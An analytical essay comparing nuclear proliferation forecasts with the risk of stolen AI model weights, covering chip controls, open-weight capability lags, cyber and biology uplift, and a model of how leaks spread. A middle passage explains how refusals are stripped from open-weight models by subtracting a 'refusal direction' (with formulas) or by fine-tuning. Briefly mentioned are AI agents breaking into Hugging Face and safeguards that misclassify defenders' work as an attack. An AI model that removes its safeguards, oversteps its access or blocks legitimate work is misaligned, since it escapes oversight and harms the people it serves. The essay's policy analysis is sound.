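Forecasters sometimes expected individual countries to take longer than they did, even while overestimating how many would get nuclear weapons. In August 1949, five days before the first Soviet test, American intelligence still considered mid-1953 the most probable date. A 1957 estimate put China's first test after 1967, but it came in 1964. But India's first test came seven years later than a 1966 estimate had projected.

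Yusuf thinks the most common mistake was to assume that a country able to build a bomb would build one. McNamara's memorandum was better than its list suggests, because it also rated how motivated each country was to get the weapon. Among countries that did not yet have one, it rated China highest, followed by Israel and the United Arab Republic (Egypt). China and Israel soon had the bomb. The memorandum rated most of the others' motivation as low or unclear. Kennedy gave only totals in public and did not mention these differences in motivation.

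Few forecasters explained how they had reached their numbers, and Yusuf found that they grew more pessimistic after the shocks of China's test, India's test and the exposure of A. Q. Khan's network. After India's test, for example, the CIA counted ten likely new nuclear states, where American intelligence had earlier counted one. Potter and Mukhatzhanova (2008), in *Divining Nuclear Intentions*, also complain that forecasts of proliferation seldom rest on empirical research or theory. They thought the 2008 predictions of rampant spread were as flawed as the earlier ones, and so far they have been right. Pelopidas (2011), in *Oracles of Proliferation*, traces the problem to a "proliferation paradigm", a view of the nuclear past and future shared by American experts and policymakers, which limits the policies they can imagine.

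### Countries that started and stopped

Ten countries have built nuclear weapons, but roughly thirty have at least seriously explored them, though counts vary with the definition. Sweden did extensive weapons research in the 1950s and 1960s, and Switzerland studied building its own bomb for decades, so Yusuf's claim that none of the European countries that abstained even started a weapons programme is too strong.

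South Korea gave up a secret nuclear weapons programme in the 1970s under American pressure. Taiwan stopped one at about the same time, started again, and had to stop for good in 1988 after a senior nuclear engineer who had been informing the CIA fled to the United States. Brazil and Argentina, which had worried about each other, opened their plants to mutual inspection around 1990. Iraq lost its programme after the Gulf War of 1991, and Libya handed over what it had bought from Khan. South Africa went furthest, building six bombs before it gave them up.

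Iraq, Libya and, very probably, Syria all tried to build nuclear weapons. Israel was not the only reason for these programmes, but it bombed a reactor in Iraq in 1981 and later one in Syria. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation points out that Israel's bomb did not set off a regional chain reaction, although rivals surround the country. That is true of finished weapons, but the lack of Arab bombs is poor evidence that no Arab government wanted one.

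### Why so few countries finished

Many governments may not have wanted the bomb very much. Potter and Mukhatzhanova review two books that explain why. Jacques Hymans argues that a leader's idea of the nation determines whether the country seeks a bomb. Etel Solingen focuses on the ruling coalition's economic plans, arguing that a government that depends on foreign trade and investment has more to lose from a weapons programme than one that has turned away from the world economy. Potter and Mukhatzhanova admire both books but think Hymans and Solingen tend to read too much into their evidence.

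Other governments wanted a bomb but couldn't get the fissile material for it, which is highly enriched uranium or plutonium. Making either one takes large plants, rare skills and years of work. Libya failed to get a bomb even though it had money and a willing supplier.

Allies of a superpower had less need for a bomb of their own. The United States promised to defend its allies in Europe and Asia, with nuclear weapons if necessary, and a 1960 intelligence estimate argued that the Europeans would refrain from building their own as long as they believed the promise. Yusuf considers the superpowers' role one of the most important influences on the pace of proliferation. But Sweden and Switzerland were neutral and had no such guarantee, so guarantees cannot fully explain why countries went without the bomb.

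Graham gives even more weight to the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), which took effect in 1970. Most countries have renounced the bomb under it. When France tested its first weapon in 1960, newspapers ran the headline "Vive La France". India's 1974 test was condemned worldwide, and India insisted that the explosion was peaceful. Graham spent much of his career negotiating such treaties for the United States, so he is not a neutral judge, but governments did change how they talked about the bomb. It is less clear how many would have built one without the treaty.

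These explanations fit different countries, and the danger that forecasters described could have been real under any of them. Some governments stopped pursuing nuclear weapons because the United States made them stop, and U.S. officials may have done this because they believed the forecasts.

### A warning that may have prevented what it predicted

*Nuclear Dominoes, US Nonproliferation Policy, and the NPT* (Miller, 2015) argues that fear of a cascade produced the policies that prevented one. Before 1964 the United States opposed its enemies getting nuclear weapons but was ambivalent about its friends getting them. President Dwight Eisenhower favoured sharing nuclear weapons with European allies. In September 1961 a State Department memorandum recommended helping India to test a nuclear device, so that a friendly Asian country would do so before communist China.

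China's nuclear test in October 1964 led President Lyndon Johnson to set up a committee under Roswell Gilpatric, a former deputy defence secretary, to decide how to respond. Dean Rusk, the secretary of state, and several others wanted to judge each country separately, and one official suggested a pool of American weapons that India or Japan could draw on. McNamara replied that "selective proliferation" would be impossible to control. The committee sided with him and recommended a treaty with the Soviet Union, security guarantees, sanctions and limits on the supply of nuclear technology. Governments began signing the NPT in 1968. In the 1970s the United States added a threat of sanctions, which Miller thinks was credible enough to deter countries that depended on the United States.

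The Dish's *Our War Against Nuclear War* (2014) quotes Miller as saying that India, Japan, Taiwan and Australia all began moving towards an arsenal after China's test, and that American efforts helped to stop all but India. The evidence is stronger for Taiwan, which had a real programme, than for Japan, whose government commissioned confidential studies in the late 1960s that advised against a bomb. Japan might well have abstained even without American efforts. Miller claims only that scholars have gone too far in rejecting the domino theory, not that Washington deserves all the credit.

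Because governments acted to prevent a nuclear cascade, the small number of new nuclear states is only weak evidence about whether their policies were needed. Suppose, using invented figures, that the danger of a cascade was equally likely to have been small or large. If it was small, the chance of seeing few new nuclear states was 90 per cent. If it was large and governments acted, the chance was 60 per cent. Seeing few new states then raises the probability that the danger was small only from 50 to 60 per cent, since 0.9 / (0.9 + 0.6) = 0.6. If governments had done nothing, and a large danger had left only a 10 per cent chance of so few new states, the same outcome would have raised that probability to 90 per cent.

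The record of sanctions is misleading in a similar way. When the threat of sanctions works, the target gives up its nuclear program and no sanctions are imposed. The countries that are sanctioned are mostly those that had already decided to accept the sanctions, which is why Miller finds that sanctions, once imposed, have usually failed. He also admits that officials may have warned of a domino effect to win support for policies they wanted for other reasons.

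Even the documents can be read in more than one way. Yusuf reports that a June 1963 intelligence estimate repeated McNamara's forecast. According to an estimate from the same month that Miller quotes, very likely the same one, a Chinese test probably would not lead India to start a weapons programme. One estimate can contain both a long list of countries that could build a bomb and a judgement that few would.

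### New pressure since 2025

Many scholars think the restraints are now weaker than at any time since the Cold War. In 2025 Vipin Narang and Pranay Vaddi, who had both worked on nuclear policy in the Biden administration, warned in *Foreign Affairs* that America's rivals were expanding their arsenals while doubts grew among its allies. New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian nuclear forces, expired in February 2026.

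In Europe, the doubts are about whether the United States would still fight for its allies. In March 2025 France's president, Emmanuel Macron, offered to discuss extending French nuclear protection to other countries, and Poland's prime minister, Donald Tusk, said his country should consider nuclear options. A year later Macron announced that France would enlarge its arsenal. South Korea has bordered a nuclear-armed enemy for twenty years, and polls there in 2025 found that about three-quarters of people wanted the country to have its own nuclear weapons. In the Middle East, Israel and the United States bombed Iran's nuclear plants in June 2025, and Saudi Arabia signed a defence pact with nuclear-armed Pakistan three months later.

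Moritz Graefrath and Mark Raymond went further in *Foreign Affairs* in November 2025, arguing that the United States should encourage Canada, Germany and Japan to build nuclear weapons. This is close to the selective proliferation that McNamara thought uncontrollable. If Miller is right that American opposition kept the numbers down, the past is a poor guide to what would happen without that opposition. No tenth nuclear state appears to have emerged so far, and most of the governments concerned are discussing protection by another country's weapons. Sixty years of exaggerated forecasts are a reason to doubt that a wave of proliferation is coming, but they would be a stronger reason if the policies of those years were still secure.

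### How stolen weights differ from a bomb

Anyone tempted to dismiss fears about stolen weights because the nuclear forecasts failed should first ask whether the same brakes exist. The scarcity of material does not carry over. A country that gives away 25 kilograms of highly enriched uranium, roughly enough for one bomb by the standard of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), has 25 kilograms less. The world's stock therefore sets a ceiling:

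number of bombs ≤ fissile material / material per bomb

Yusuf cites figures for 2007 of about 1,396 tonnes of highly enriched uranium and 490 tonnes of separated plutonium. That is enough for about 117,000 bombs, assuming 25 kilograms of uranium or 8 kilograms of plutonium per bomb. This limit is high, but a few governments own and guard nearly all the material. Model weights have no such limit because they can be copied.

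Inspectors can weigh fissile material, measure its composition and compare it with a plant's records, but large uncertainties remain. The uranium figure has a margin of error of 300 tonnes, enough for 12,000 bombs, mostly because of uncertainty about Russia. The IAEA estimated that Iran had about 440 kilograms of uranium enriched to 60 per cent just before the attacks of June 2025, and afterwards it could not verify where the material was. Inspectors still knew roughly how much they were looking for, whereas nobody could say even roughly how many copies of stolen weights existed.

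A bomb programme also takes years, which may be the most important difference. Yusuf gives rough timelines of five years from decision to bomb in north-east Asia and ten in the Middle East. During those years spies can discover the programme, allies can offer protection and other governments can threaten sanctions. Nearly ten years passed between China's first test and India's, and governments wrote the NPT in between. Someone with access to stolen weights can copy them in hours, so a second holder could have the file before the developer had noticed the theft.

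A theft of model weights might never raise the alarm that a nuclear test does. Miller considers tests the strongest trigger of domino fears, because a test proves that a country has the bomb and forces governments to respond. A state that runs stolen weights on its own servers has no reason to test anything in public. This secrecy removes some of the pressure towards a cascade, since rivals don't react to a theft they haven't heard of and a government can hardly gain prestige from a copy it has to hide. But without a warning, governments may not act to stop the spread.

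Cascade theory is mainly about demand, or why a country that could build a bomb might come to want one. Many people already want a more capable AI model, whether or not a rival has it, because it is useful for ordinary work as well as for attacks. The spread of stolen weights therefore depends mainly on supply, meaning whether any holder loses the file, sells it or gives it away. Explanations of nuclear restraint that rely on weak demand, such as Solingen's, thus offer little reassurance. A government that fears for its trade may give up a bomb that would take years to build, but it risks much less by accepting a file that it can use in secret.

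Demand still matters. If a government learned that a rival was using a stolen model, it might order its own spies to steal the same one, which would be a small cascade of the traditional kind. Hosted access could reduce demand among allies, as a nuclear guarantee does, by letting them benefit from a model without holding its weights. Legal open-weight models, which have no nuclear equivalent, also reduce the need to steal, even if they are slightly older.

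### Chips as the nearest match to fissile material

Computing hardware resembles fissile material more closely than weights do. A chip has to be manufactured and can be in only one place at a time. The Taiwanese company TSMC makes most of the advanced ones, using machines that only ASML, a Dutch company, produces. In *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024), Girish Sastry, Lennart Heim and colleagues argue that governments can control computing power more easily than data or algorithms, because it can be detected and measured, suppliers can withhold it, and few companies produce it. Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang propose in *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) that governments track advanced AI chips much as they track fissile material.

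The nuclear comparison fits the training of a leading model, which takes tens of thousands of chips in buildings that use as much electricity as a town. These buildings are the closest thing in AI to an enrichment plant, and they are visible by satellite. But a thief who takes the weights skips training, much as a country that stole finished bombs, rather than centrifuge drawings, would skip enrichment.

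Running the stolen model is much harder to prevent, because one server with eight chips can be enough. If the world had four million suitable chips, a modest assumption now that Nvidia sells millions a year, one such server would be one part in 500,000 of the total. The uranium for one bomb was about one part in 56,000 of the world's stock in 2007. Both shares are tiny, but governments guard most of that uranium, while chip makers sell to thousands of ordinary businesses that rent the chips out by the hour. Chips also give off no radiation to help inspectors find them. And engineers keep finding ways to run an equally capable model on less hardware, while the amount of uranium in a simple bomb changes little.

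Chip controls can therefore do more to slow a holder who wants to train a successor model than to reduce the number of holders. They also take time to work, because existing chips keep running for years after the supply is cut off.

Some writers reject the nuclear comparison for AI policy. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that non-proliferation would be very hard to enforce because the knowledge needed to build capable models is widespread and the cost of building them keeps falling. They also fear that restricting AI to a few companies would concentrate power and leave society relying on those companies never to fail. They would rather strengthen defences against misuse. Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member, makes a similar case in *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse* (2025).

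Both objections are persuasive mainly against trying to stop others from building comparable models. They are weaker against guarding a particular file, which a developer can do without controlling what others invent. But if others can soon build or download an equally good model, keeping the file secret only delays the spread of its abilities. Nuclear controls had a longer-lasting effect because a country that wants a bomb still has to obtain uranium or plutonium, eighty years after the first bomb.

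## Does a leaked dangerous model permanently raise what attackers can do?

Many attackers can't build good tools or afford to buy them, so they depend on what is freely available. The capability floor is what even an attacker with modest means can do with models that anyone can obtain. If a state steals a model and keeps it secret, the floor doesn't change. It rises once anyone can download the weights, or once so many people have them that an ordinary criminal can get a copy cheaply.

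The floor on what attackers can do is different for each kind of attack, because a model can be excellent at finding software flaws but of little help in a laboratory. The floor describes what attackers can attempt, not how often they succeed, so the same model does less damage after software makers have repaired the flaws it can find.

### Why the rise could be permanent

Since nobody can recall a published file, an attacker ten years from now could do at least what the model allowed on the day it leaked. By then, more people might be able to run it, and they might get more out of it.

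The model's refusals would not hold them back for long. As a model reads a prompt, each layer turns the text into long lists of numbers called activations. In 2024 Andy Arditi and colleagues compared the activations for harmful and harmless requests in 13 open-weight models. They found that refusal depended largely on a single direction, which they calculated as a difference between two averages:

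*r* = average activation for harmful requests − average activation for harmless requests

After scaling *r* to length 1, they removed that component from every activation *x*:

*x*′ = *x* − (*x* · *r*) *r*

The models then mostly stopped refusing, and their other abilities changed little. Someone who has the weights can make the same subtraction permanent by editing them, without any training.

Hobbyists call this abliteration. CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight* reports that a search for "abliterated" on Hugging Face brings up more than 8,000 models, though many must be variants of the same few originals. Retraining can also remove a model's refusals. In 2024 Dmitrii Volkov of Palisade Research, an AI safety group, removed them from the 70-billion-parameter version of Llama 3 this way in half an hour on a single chip.

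The method still works on recent models. *Anthropic's GLM-5.3 concerns put US-China, open AI debate back in focus* (Kumari, 2026) describes how Anthropic abliterated GLM-5.3, an open-weight model that the Chinese company Z.ai released in August 2026. The altered model refused less and could still do most of its normal tasks.

It is harder to teach a model something it never learned. In the 2025 study *Deep Ignorance*, Kyle O'Brien and colleagues filtered texts about dangerous biology out of the training data of several small models. The models stayed largely ignorant of the subject even after further training on 300 million tokens of such texts, although they could use the information when a prompt contained it. If the developer of a stolen model had filtered its data this way, the thief would have to supply the missing knowledge. But a developer that wants to sell its best model to biologists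 has a reason to filter less strictly.

Hardware gets cheaper slowly. Renting a server for a trillion-parameter model costs about $17,500 a month at the price assumed earlier. If rents halve every two and a half years, the same server will cost about $4,400 a month in five years, which a small gang could afford but most hobbyists could not.

Better software around the model may help attackers sooner. In 2023 Tom Davidson and colleagues reviewed ways of improving a finished model, such as letting it use other programs or try a problem several times. Most of these improved results on the relevant tasks as much as a fivefold increase in training computing power would have, and they usually cost less than 1 per cent of what the original training cost. Mozilla's *Behind the Scenes Hardening Firefox with Claude Mythos Preview* (2026) attributes the company's sudden success in finding bugs partly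 to better models and partly to better methods of steering and combining them. People who hold a leaked model could adopt such methods years after the leak.

### What the public would have had anyway

All of this also applies to models that companies publish deliberately. Zhang uses the term marginal risk for the amount by which a model increases risk beyond what is already within reach. For a leak, the comparison has to include models that will come within reach soon afterwards. If a company was going to publish an equally capable model in six months, the floor would have risen permanently in six months without any theft, and the leak only brought the date forward:

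months gained by attackers = catch-up lag − months from the closed model's release to the leak

The catch-up lag is the time between a closed model reaching a capability and an open-weight model matching it. If the lag is six months from the closed model's release, a leak six months or more after release gives attackers no added capability. If a thief takes the model two months before release and publishes it immediately, attackers get the capability eight months before they could have gotten it from an open-weight model.

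The holders might improve the leaked model during this time, so an open-weight model would have to match the improved version. But most of those improvements would also work on open-weight models, so this probably lengthens the interval only a little. More seriously, some of the harm can outlast the interval. Hackers who break into a company during those months may still be in its network a year later, and nobody can undo the theft of its data.

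### How far behind open-weight models are

Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, estimated in May 2026 that open-weight models were an average of about four months behind the best models in the world. For each day from 1 January to 28 May, it took the open-weight model with the highest score on its Capabilities Index and counted back to the last date when the world's best model was not significantly better. Epoch had earlier found an average lag of three months for January 2023 to October 2025.

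The test for whether an open-weight model has caught up is lenient. Epoch recalculated the scores many times from random samples of its data, and counted an open-weight model as having caught up if it scored higher than the closed model in at least 5 per cent of the recalculations. Requiring its best estimate to be higher than the closed model's would make the average lag six months. Epoch also says the true lag may be longer, because open-weight models tend to do worse on tests whose questions are private, and because the index leaves out some of the strongest closed models, which their developers have not released. These missing models are especially important for theft, since an unreleased model may be the one most worth stealing.

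A lag in months doesn't show how large the gap in ability is. *How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, 2026) compares models on another combined index. Z.ai's GLM-5.2 scored 51 in June, matching a closed model from 3.4 months earlier, while the best closed model at the time, Fable 5, scored 60. A leak of Fable 5 would therefore have raised the minimum ability available to attackers much more than a 3.4-month lag suggests.

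Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) measured hacking ability separately. Its *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from July 2026, finds that open-weight models lag the frontier by four to seven months. On 70 short tasks, GLM-5.2 did about as well as Claude Opus 4.6, which was four months older. AISI also tested models in a simulated company network of about 20 machines, where a complete attack takes 32 steps and would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. There GLM-5.2 got only as far as Claude Opus 4.5, which was almost seven months older. Internal tests of models released between January and September 2025 had shown a lag of six to ten months.

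AISI treats the seven-month figure as weaker evidence because it used few simulated networks and they had no defenders. It also made no special effort to maximize the open-weight models' performance, so they may be slightly less far behind than the results suggest. The results cover only hacking, and AISI warned that they do not predict how quickly open-weight models will match the large jump that Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 made in April.

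Evidence from the next open-weight models was mixed. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), a joint evaluation by UK AISI and the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), found Moonshot's K3 significantly weaker than the newest closed models. According to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026), Z.ai trained a later model, GLM-5.3, specifically to find software flaws by letting it practise in controlled environments.

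*GLM-5.3 and the Spread of Advanced Cyber Capabilities*, a report from Anthropic (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026), compares how well GLM-5.3 and Mythos Preview build complete exploits. Kumari reports that on ExploitBench, a test based on flaws in the part of Google Chrome that runs JavaScript, GLM-5.3 succeeded in 50 of 410 attempts and Mythos Preview in 56. That would put the lag on this skill at about five months. In simulated tests, simple techniques got past GLM-5.3's safeguards between 64 and 100 per cent of the time, but none of them worked on Claude with its safeguards in place.

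Anthropic sells closed models that compete with Z.ai's, so it benefits from a report that makes open-weight models look dangerous. But Fasano and colleagues also admit that a cheaper rival has nearly matched a model Anthropic had presented as exceptional. CAISI had separately judged GLM-5.3 the most capable open-weight model for hacking. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* summarises a broader comparison from October 2026 that puts GLM-5.3 six to seven months behind the best closed models in hacking. This suggests that GLM-5.3 is somewhat weaker than Mythos Preview overall, even if the two are close on ExploitBench.

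The comparison of safeguards is less relevant to theft, because a thief would run the model without the classifiers and could remove the refusals. A stolen Claude might be no harder to misuse than GLM-5.3.

All these estimates put the lag at between three and seven months, but they measure different things. The lag could be four months for general ability but much longer for the particular skill that makes a stolen model dangerous. The companies accused of distilling American models may also fall further behind if they lose access to those models' answers.

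### When a leaked model could stay the best available

The leak would permanently raise what attackers can do if developers stopped publishing models as capable as the stolen one. No legally available model would then surpass it, so attackers would keep using it until someone leaked a better one.

Some developers have already become more cautious about releasing weights. Meta's Muse Spark and Alibaba's Qwen 3.6 Plus were available only through a hosted service, according to Epoch's list of models, although both companies had published the weights of many earlier models. Z.ai held back the weights of GLM-5.3 for two weeks while it tested and strengthened the safeguards. Baptista and Chen quote Gabriel Wagner of Concordia AI, a Beijing consultancy, who believed this was the first time a Chinese developer had publicly given safety as a reason for such a delay. But Z.ai meant the delay to be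 temporary, and *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* contrasts it with the lasting restrictions that OpenAI and Anthropic put on their strongest hacking models.

A government could also forbid open-weight releases. Lawfare cites an Axios source close to the Trump administration who said that leading AI companies or their allies lobby for a ban every three to five months. But in July 2026 more than 70 companies, including Google, Microsoft and Nvidia, signed a letter urging policymakers not to prohibit open-weight models. An American ban alone would do little to limit what attackers can do, because they could still download Chinese models, which include many of the strongest open-weight ones. If China joined the ban, open-weight models might stop improving at the skills it covered.

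An effective ban on publishing strong models would make it more important to guard closed ones. While companies keep publishing such models, a leak gives attackers new capabilities only a few months earlier than they would otherwise get them. If a ban held for ten years, a single leak could undo most of its effect.

### Falling costs and the time to adapt

In *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (2023), Konstantin Pilz, Lennart Heim and Nicholas Brown explain why dangerous abilities spread even without theft. Training a model to a given level gets cheaper over time, because chips get cheaper and engineers find methods that need less computing power. They say this has two effects. More people can afford to train a model of a given ability (the access effect), and everyone, including the companies that spend the most, can get a better model for the same money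 (the performance effect).

Suppose the cost of training a model to a given level of ability falls by two-thirds every year. A model that cost $90 million to train would cost $30 million a year later and $10 million after two years, so many more companies could afford to train one. But a leader that keeps spending $900 million a year benefits from the same progress and can train a much better model. Pilz, Heim and Brown therefore expect the biggest spenders to discover new abilities first and usually to stay ahead while older abilities spread.

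Anyone who gets a leaked model's weights can use that model without paying to train it. The leak doesn't give them the leading developers' next models, so defenders with access to those may still be ahead of attackers. That lead is valuable in computer security, but much less so against a weapon that is deadly no matter what the defenders have.

Helen Toner built on this reasoning in *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, arguing that as costs fall, keeping an ability from everyone who might misuse it requires increasingly intrusive controls. She would instead prepare for wide access during what she calls an adaptation buffer, the time between an ability's first appearance in a leading model and its general availability. In that time, society can see what is coming and use the leading model to prepare.

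On this view, the worst thing about a leak is that it shortens the buffer:

months of exposure = months defenders need − months before attackers get the ability

If defenders need nine months to prepare for a capability that would have become public after six, they are exposed for three months. A leak after one month raises that to eight. A secret theft can also shorten the time defenders have to prepare, if the thief starts attacking before they are ready.

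Toner's plan depends on people using the time. In June 2026 the cybersecurity agencies of the Five Eyes countries warned that AI was months away from greatly accelerating attacks. But Axios' *China's AI advances collide with U.S. safety debate* (2026) reports that infighting in Washington and confusion over how to measure the risk were slowing preparations. Attackers may also adapt faster than defenders. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't* cites Henry Papadatos of SaferAI, a French non-profit, who points out that a ransomware gang can change its tactics in a week, which is faster than a hospital can adapt. He concludes that companies should not publish models with dangerous abilities.

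Some think it is already too late to keep strong hacking models from attackers. *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot* (Uren, 2026) argues that these models are now freely available, so organisations have to be ready for attackers who use them. *GLM-5.2, not Mythos, is the real security emergency* (Saxe) likewise calls for less discussion of how to deny attackers access to the leading models. Even if they are right about today's models, a leak could still deprive defenders of several months to prepare for the next generation.

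### Software: defenders can use the same model

The release of Mythos Preview to selected companies tested Toner's idea in practice. Fasano and colleagues say that the programme, Project Glasswing, found more than 10,000 flaws in important software before attackers had a comparable model. CryptoSlate's *Firefox finds 20 year old bug and patches 14 months of fixes* reports that Mozilla fixed 423 security bugs in Firefox in April 2026, about as many as in the previous 14 months combined. If a program has a limited number of serious flaws, such repairs could eventually leave few for attackers to exploit with a leaked model.

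Mozilla's *The zero-days are numbered* says that defenders "finally have a chance to win, decisively". But Mozilla is in an unusually good position because it had early access to the model, it has a skilled security team, and most copies of Firefox update themselves. The maker of a hospital scanner or factory controller may have none of these advantages, and the device's owner may be unable to switch it off for an update.

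A fix can help attackers by showing them where the flaw was. Anthropic gave Mythos Preview 18 recent security patches for Firefox, and the model built working exploits from eight of them. From 21 patches for the core of Windows, where it could not read the source code, it built eight complete exploits that gave an ordinary user full control of the computer. Few experts could do this work before, and they needed time to work out what a patch had changed. Mozilla normally keeps detailed bug reports private for several months to protect people who are slow to update, but attackers can still examine the change in the program itself.

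Epoch reported in October 2026 that GLM-5.3 could do something similar. It built working exploits for six Firefox releases from fixes that were already public but had not yet reached users. Each exploit cost roughly $1,000 and would have required only one click from the victim. Smaller models are cheaper still. In a test Kumari describes, GLM-5.3-Flash combined two known flaws into an exploit after 20 minutes of human attention and eight hours of computing, which cost $20.40. Flash has 320 billion parameters, so at 4 bits each its weights take up 160 GB. The blogger jyn thinks just about anyone with some savings can run it day and night.

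So far, there is no visible sign of the feared wave of attacks. *GLM-5.3* (Blanco, 2026) cites the AI researcher Nathan Lambert, who knew of no serious attack publicly attributed to the GLM-5.3 model more than a month after its release. This is only modest evidence against the most alarming forecasts, because victims can seldom tell which model an attacker used, and a careful group may prepare for months. Old flaws also stay useful for a long time. Attackers were still using the EternalBlue exploit four years after Microsoft fixed the flaw it relies on.

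Open weights also help defenders when closed models block their work. Hugging Face used open-weight models to investigate a break-in by OpenAI's agents in July, because the safeguards on Claude Opus and Fable misclassified the investigation as an attack. A leaked model could help defenders in the same way, but less than an open release of the same model would, because most hospitals and software companies would avoid stolen weights that criminals would be willing to use.

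### Biology: countermeasures take longer

Protecting people against a new virus takes much longer than updating software. Chinese scientists published the genetic sequence of the virus that causes COVID-19 in January 2020, and Britain approved the first fully tested vaccine that December. This was the fastest vaccine development in history, yet about 1.5 million people had died by then, and most countries waited much longer for enough doses. Better ventilation, stocks of protective masks and laboratories that can quickly recognise a new disease would help against many pathogens, but they take years to fund and build.

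Some biological defences are quicker to improve. Companies that make DNA to order can use screening software to check whether a customer has asked for part of a dangerous organism. In October 2025 Microsoft researchers reported in *Science* that AI-redesigned versions of known toxins had evaded this software. After an update, it caught about 97 per cent of the versions most likely to work. Screening doesn't stop customers who order from companies that don't use it.

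Biology also differs from hacking on the attacker's side. An exploit is text, so a model can write, test and correct it without help. Someone making a pathogen has to obtain materials and handle living cells, which a model can only advise on.

The best test of that advice is a randomised trial that Active Site, a research organisation, ran in the summer of 2025 and published in February 2026. In the trial, 153 novices had eight weeks in a laboratory to attempt harmless tasks that resemble the steps of producing a virus from its genetic code. Half could use the internet and leading AI models of the time, and the other half could use only the internet. The core tasks were completed by 5.2 per cent of the AI group (about four people) and 6.6 per cent of the internet-only group (about five).

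With so few successes, the trial could not have detected a moderate effect on the complete sequence. The AI group did better on four of the five individual tasks. In growing cells, for example, 69 per cent succeeded with AI and 55 per cent without it. When the researchers combined the tasks afterwards, they estimated that AI made success about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. The models might have lowered the success rate by about a quarter or more than doubled it. The trial makes it unlikely that mid-2025 models turned most novices into capable virologists, but nobody appears to have published a similar laboratory trial with the models of 2026.

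AI helps much more when the work stays on a computer. In another study from February 2026, *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, novices with AI models were about four times as accurate as novices with only the internet. They also beat experts on three of the four tests that had expert results. The difference between the two studies suggests that a lack of practical skill was still a serious obstacle, though a model that watched a novice through a camera and corrected mistakes might reduce it.

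Developers consider their newer models more dangerous. Anthropic treats Mythos 5 as able to help people make known chemical or biological weapons, a level it calls CB-1. In June it judged that the model did not reach CB-2, the level for new kinds of weapon, but found this much less clear than for earlier models. In the same document, Anthropic says that Mythos 5 without safeguards "can significantly uplift well-resourced threat actors". A thief with the weights would have that version. Anthropic is judging its own product, but these judgements go against its commercial interest, apart from the publicity value of a powerful model.

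Anthropic reached the same verdict on the later Mythos 5.1. MCNAIR, an outside group that reviewed the public evidence, found that this verdict depended mostly on experts and non-experts working with the model and noticing its failures, such as weak strategic judgement and unreliable confidence in its own technical advice. Such tests show what the model could not do for those people in the time they had, but someone with a stolen copy could keep trying for years, with better supporting software.

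It is unclear how much a leak would add to what open-weight models already offer in biology. Zhang reports that in OpenAI's 2025 test of practical biological knowledge, the company's open-weight model gpt-oss-120b scored only 1.2 percentage points below its best closed model, and that Chinese open-weight models did about as well. Judged by that test alone, a leak of the closed model would have added almost nothing. But an attacker has to do more than answer questions, and nobody has published an equally careful comparison for Mythos 5.

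If open-weight models keep up in biology, a leak lengthens the period of exposure only by the time between the leak and the open release. Suppose defenders need nine months to prepare for a new hacking ability and five years for a new biological one, and that an open-weight model would follow in six months. A leak after one month extends the exposure to hacking from three months to eight, and the exposure to biological misuse from 54 months to 59. The five extra months could still be terrible, since one pandemic could kill millions, but most of the biological danger would come from the open release.

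If the developers of open-weight models removed dangerous biology from their training data, as O'Brien and colleagues did, their models might overtake a stolen one in mathematics and programming within months but never match it in virology. Attackers could then get more help with biological misuse from the stolen model than from open-weight ones for many years, even after nobody wanted it for anything else.

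## How likely is one theft to end with everyone having the model?

If an open-weight model soon matches the stolen one, a leak gives attackers only a few extra months, so it matters how quickly stolen weights become public. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) found no confirmed theft, so nobody can measure that speed directly. A simple calculation can still show how private spread and publication combine, and which unknowns matter most. The rates below are illustrative, not estimates.

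### Private copies and publication

Suppose one thief has the weights. Each holder creates new private holders at a rate of *a* per year, by losing, selling or giving away the file, and publishes the weights at a rate of *b* per year. All holders behave alike and independently, and no copy ever disappears. If *a* is 0.2 and *b* is 0.05, a holder creates a new holder every five years on average and publishes the weights after an average of twenty years.

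Let *S* be the chance that nothing is public yet. At first the thief may publish, which ends the secrecy, or may pass the file on. After that there are two holders, and the weights stay private only if both of them, and everyone who later gets the file from them, keep quiet. The chance of that is *S* × *S*. This gives

change in *S* per year = *a* × *S*² − (*a* + *b*) × *S*

Starting from *S* = 1 on the day of the theft, the solution after *T* years is

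*S* = (*a* + *b*) / (*a* + *b* × e^((*a* + *b*)*T*))

The sum *a* + *b* is the rate at which a holder passes on the file, whether privately or publicly. The exponential term grows with time because each new holder can create others, and it multiplies *b* because each of them might also publish. At the start the exponential equals 1, so *S* is also 1. The denominator then grows without limit and *S* falls towards zero, unless *b* is zero. The part of this calculation that covers private sharing is old. *Re-inventing Willis* describes how Yule used the same kind of process to model the number of species in a genus, with each species giving rise to new ones at a constant rate.

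With *a* = 0.2 and *b* = 0.05, the chance that somebody publishes reaches one half after a little more than seven years and about 69 per cent after ten. If no holder ever passed the file on, the ten-year chance would be 39 per cent. Private spread raises the chance by adding holders who could publish. If nobody published, there would be about seven holders on average after ten years.

The chance that everyone has the model within six months of the theft is about 2.6 per cent. Almost all of that comes from the first thief, since the chance would still be 2.5 per cent without any private spread. If both rates were ten times higher, the six-month chance would be about 33 per cent. The chance after five years at the original rates is the same, because multiplying both rates by ten has the same effect as waiting ten times as long.

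### Spread against the catch-up lag

On these numbers, one theft will probably lead to everyone having the model eventually, but probably not before an open-weight model has caught up. Published estimates of that lag run from three to seven months. Suppose the lag is six months and the theft happens on the day the closed model first reaches a given capability. Averaged over all outcomes, including the many in which nobody publishes the weights in time, the public would get that capability only about two days earlier than it would have without the theft. If the rates were ten times higher, the average would be about four weeks.

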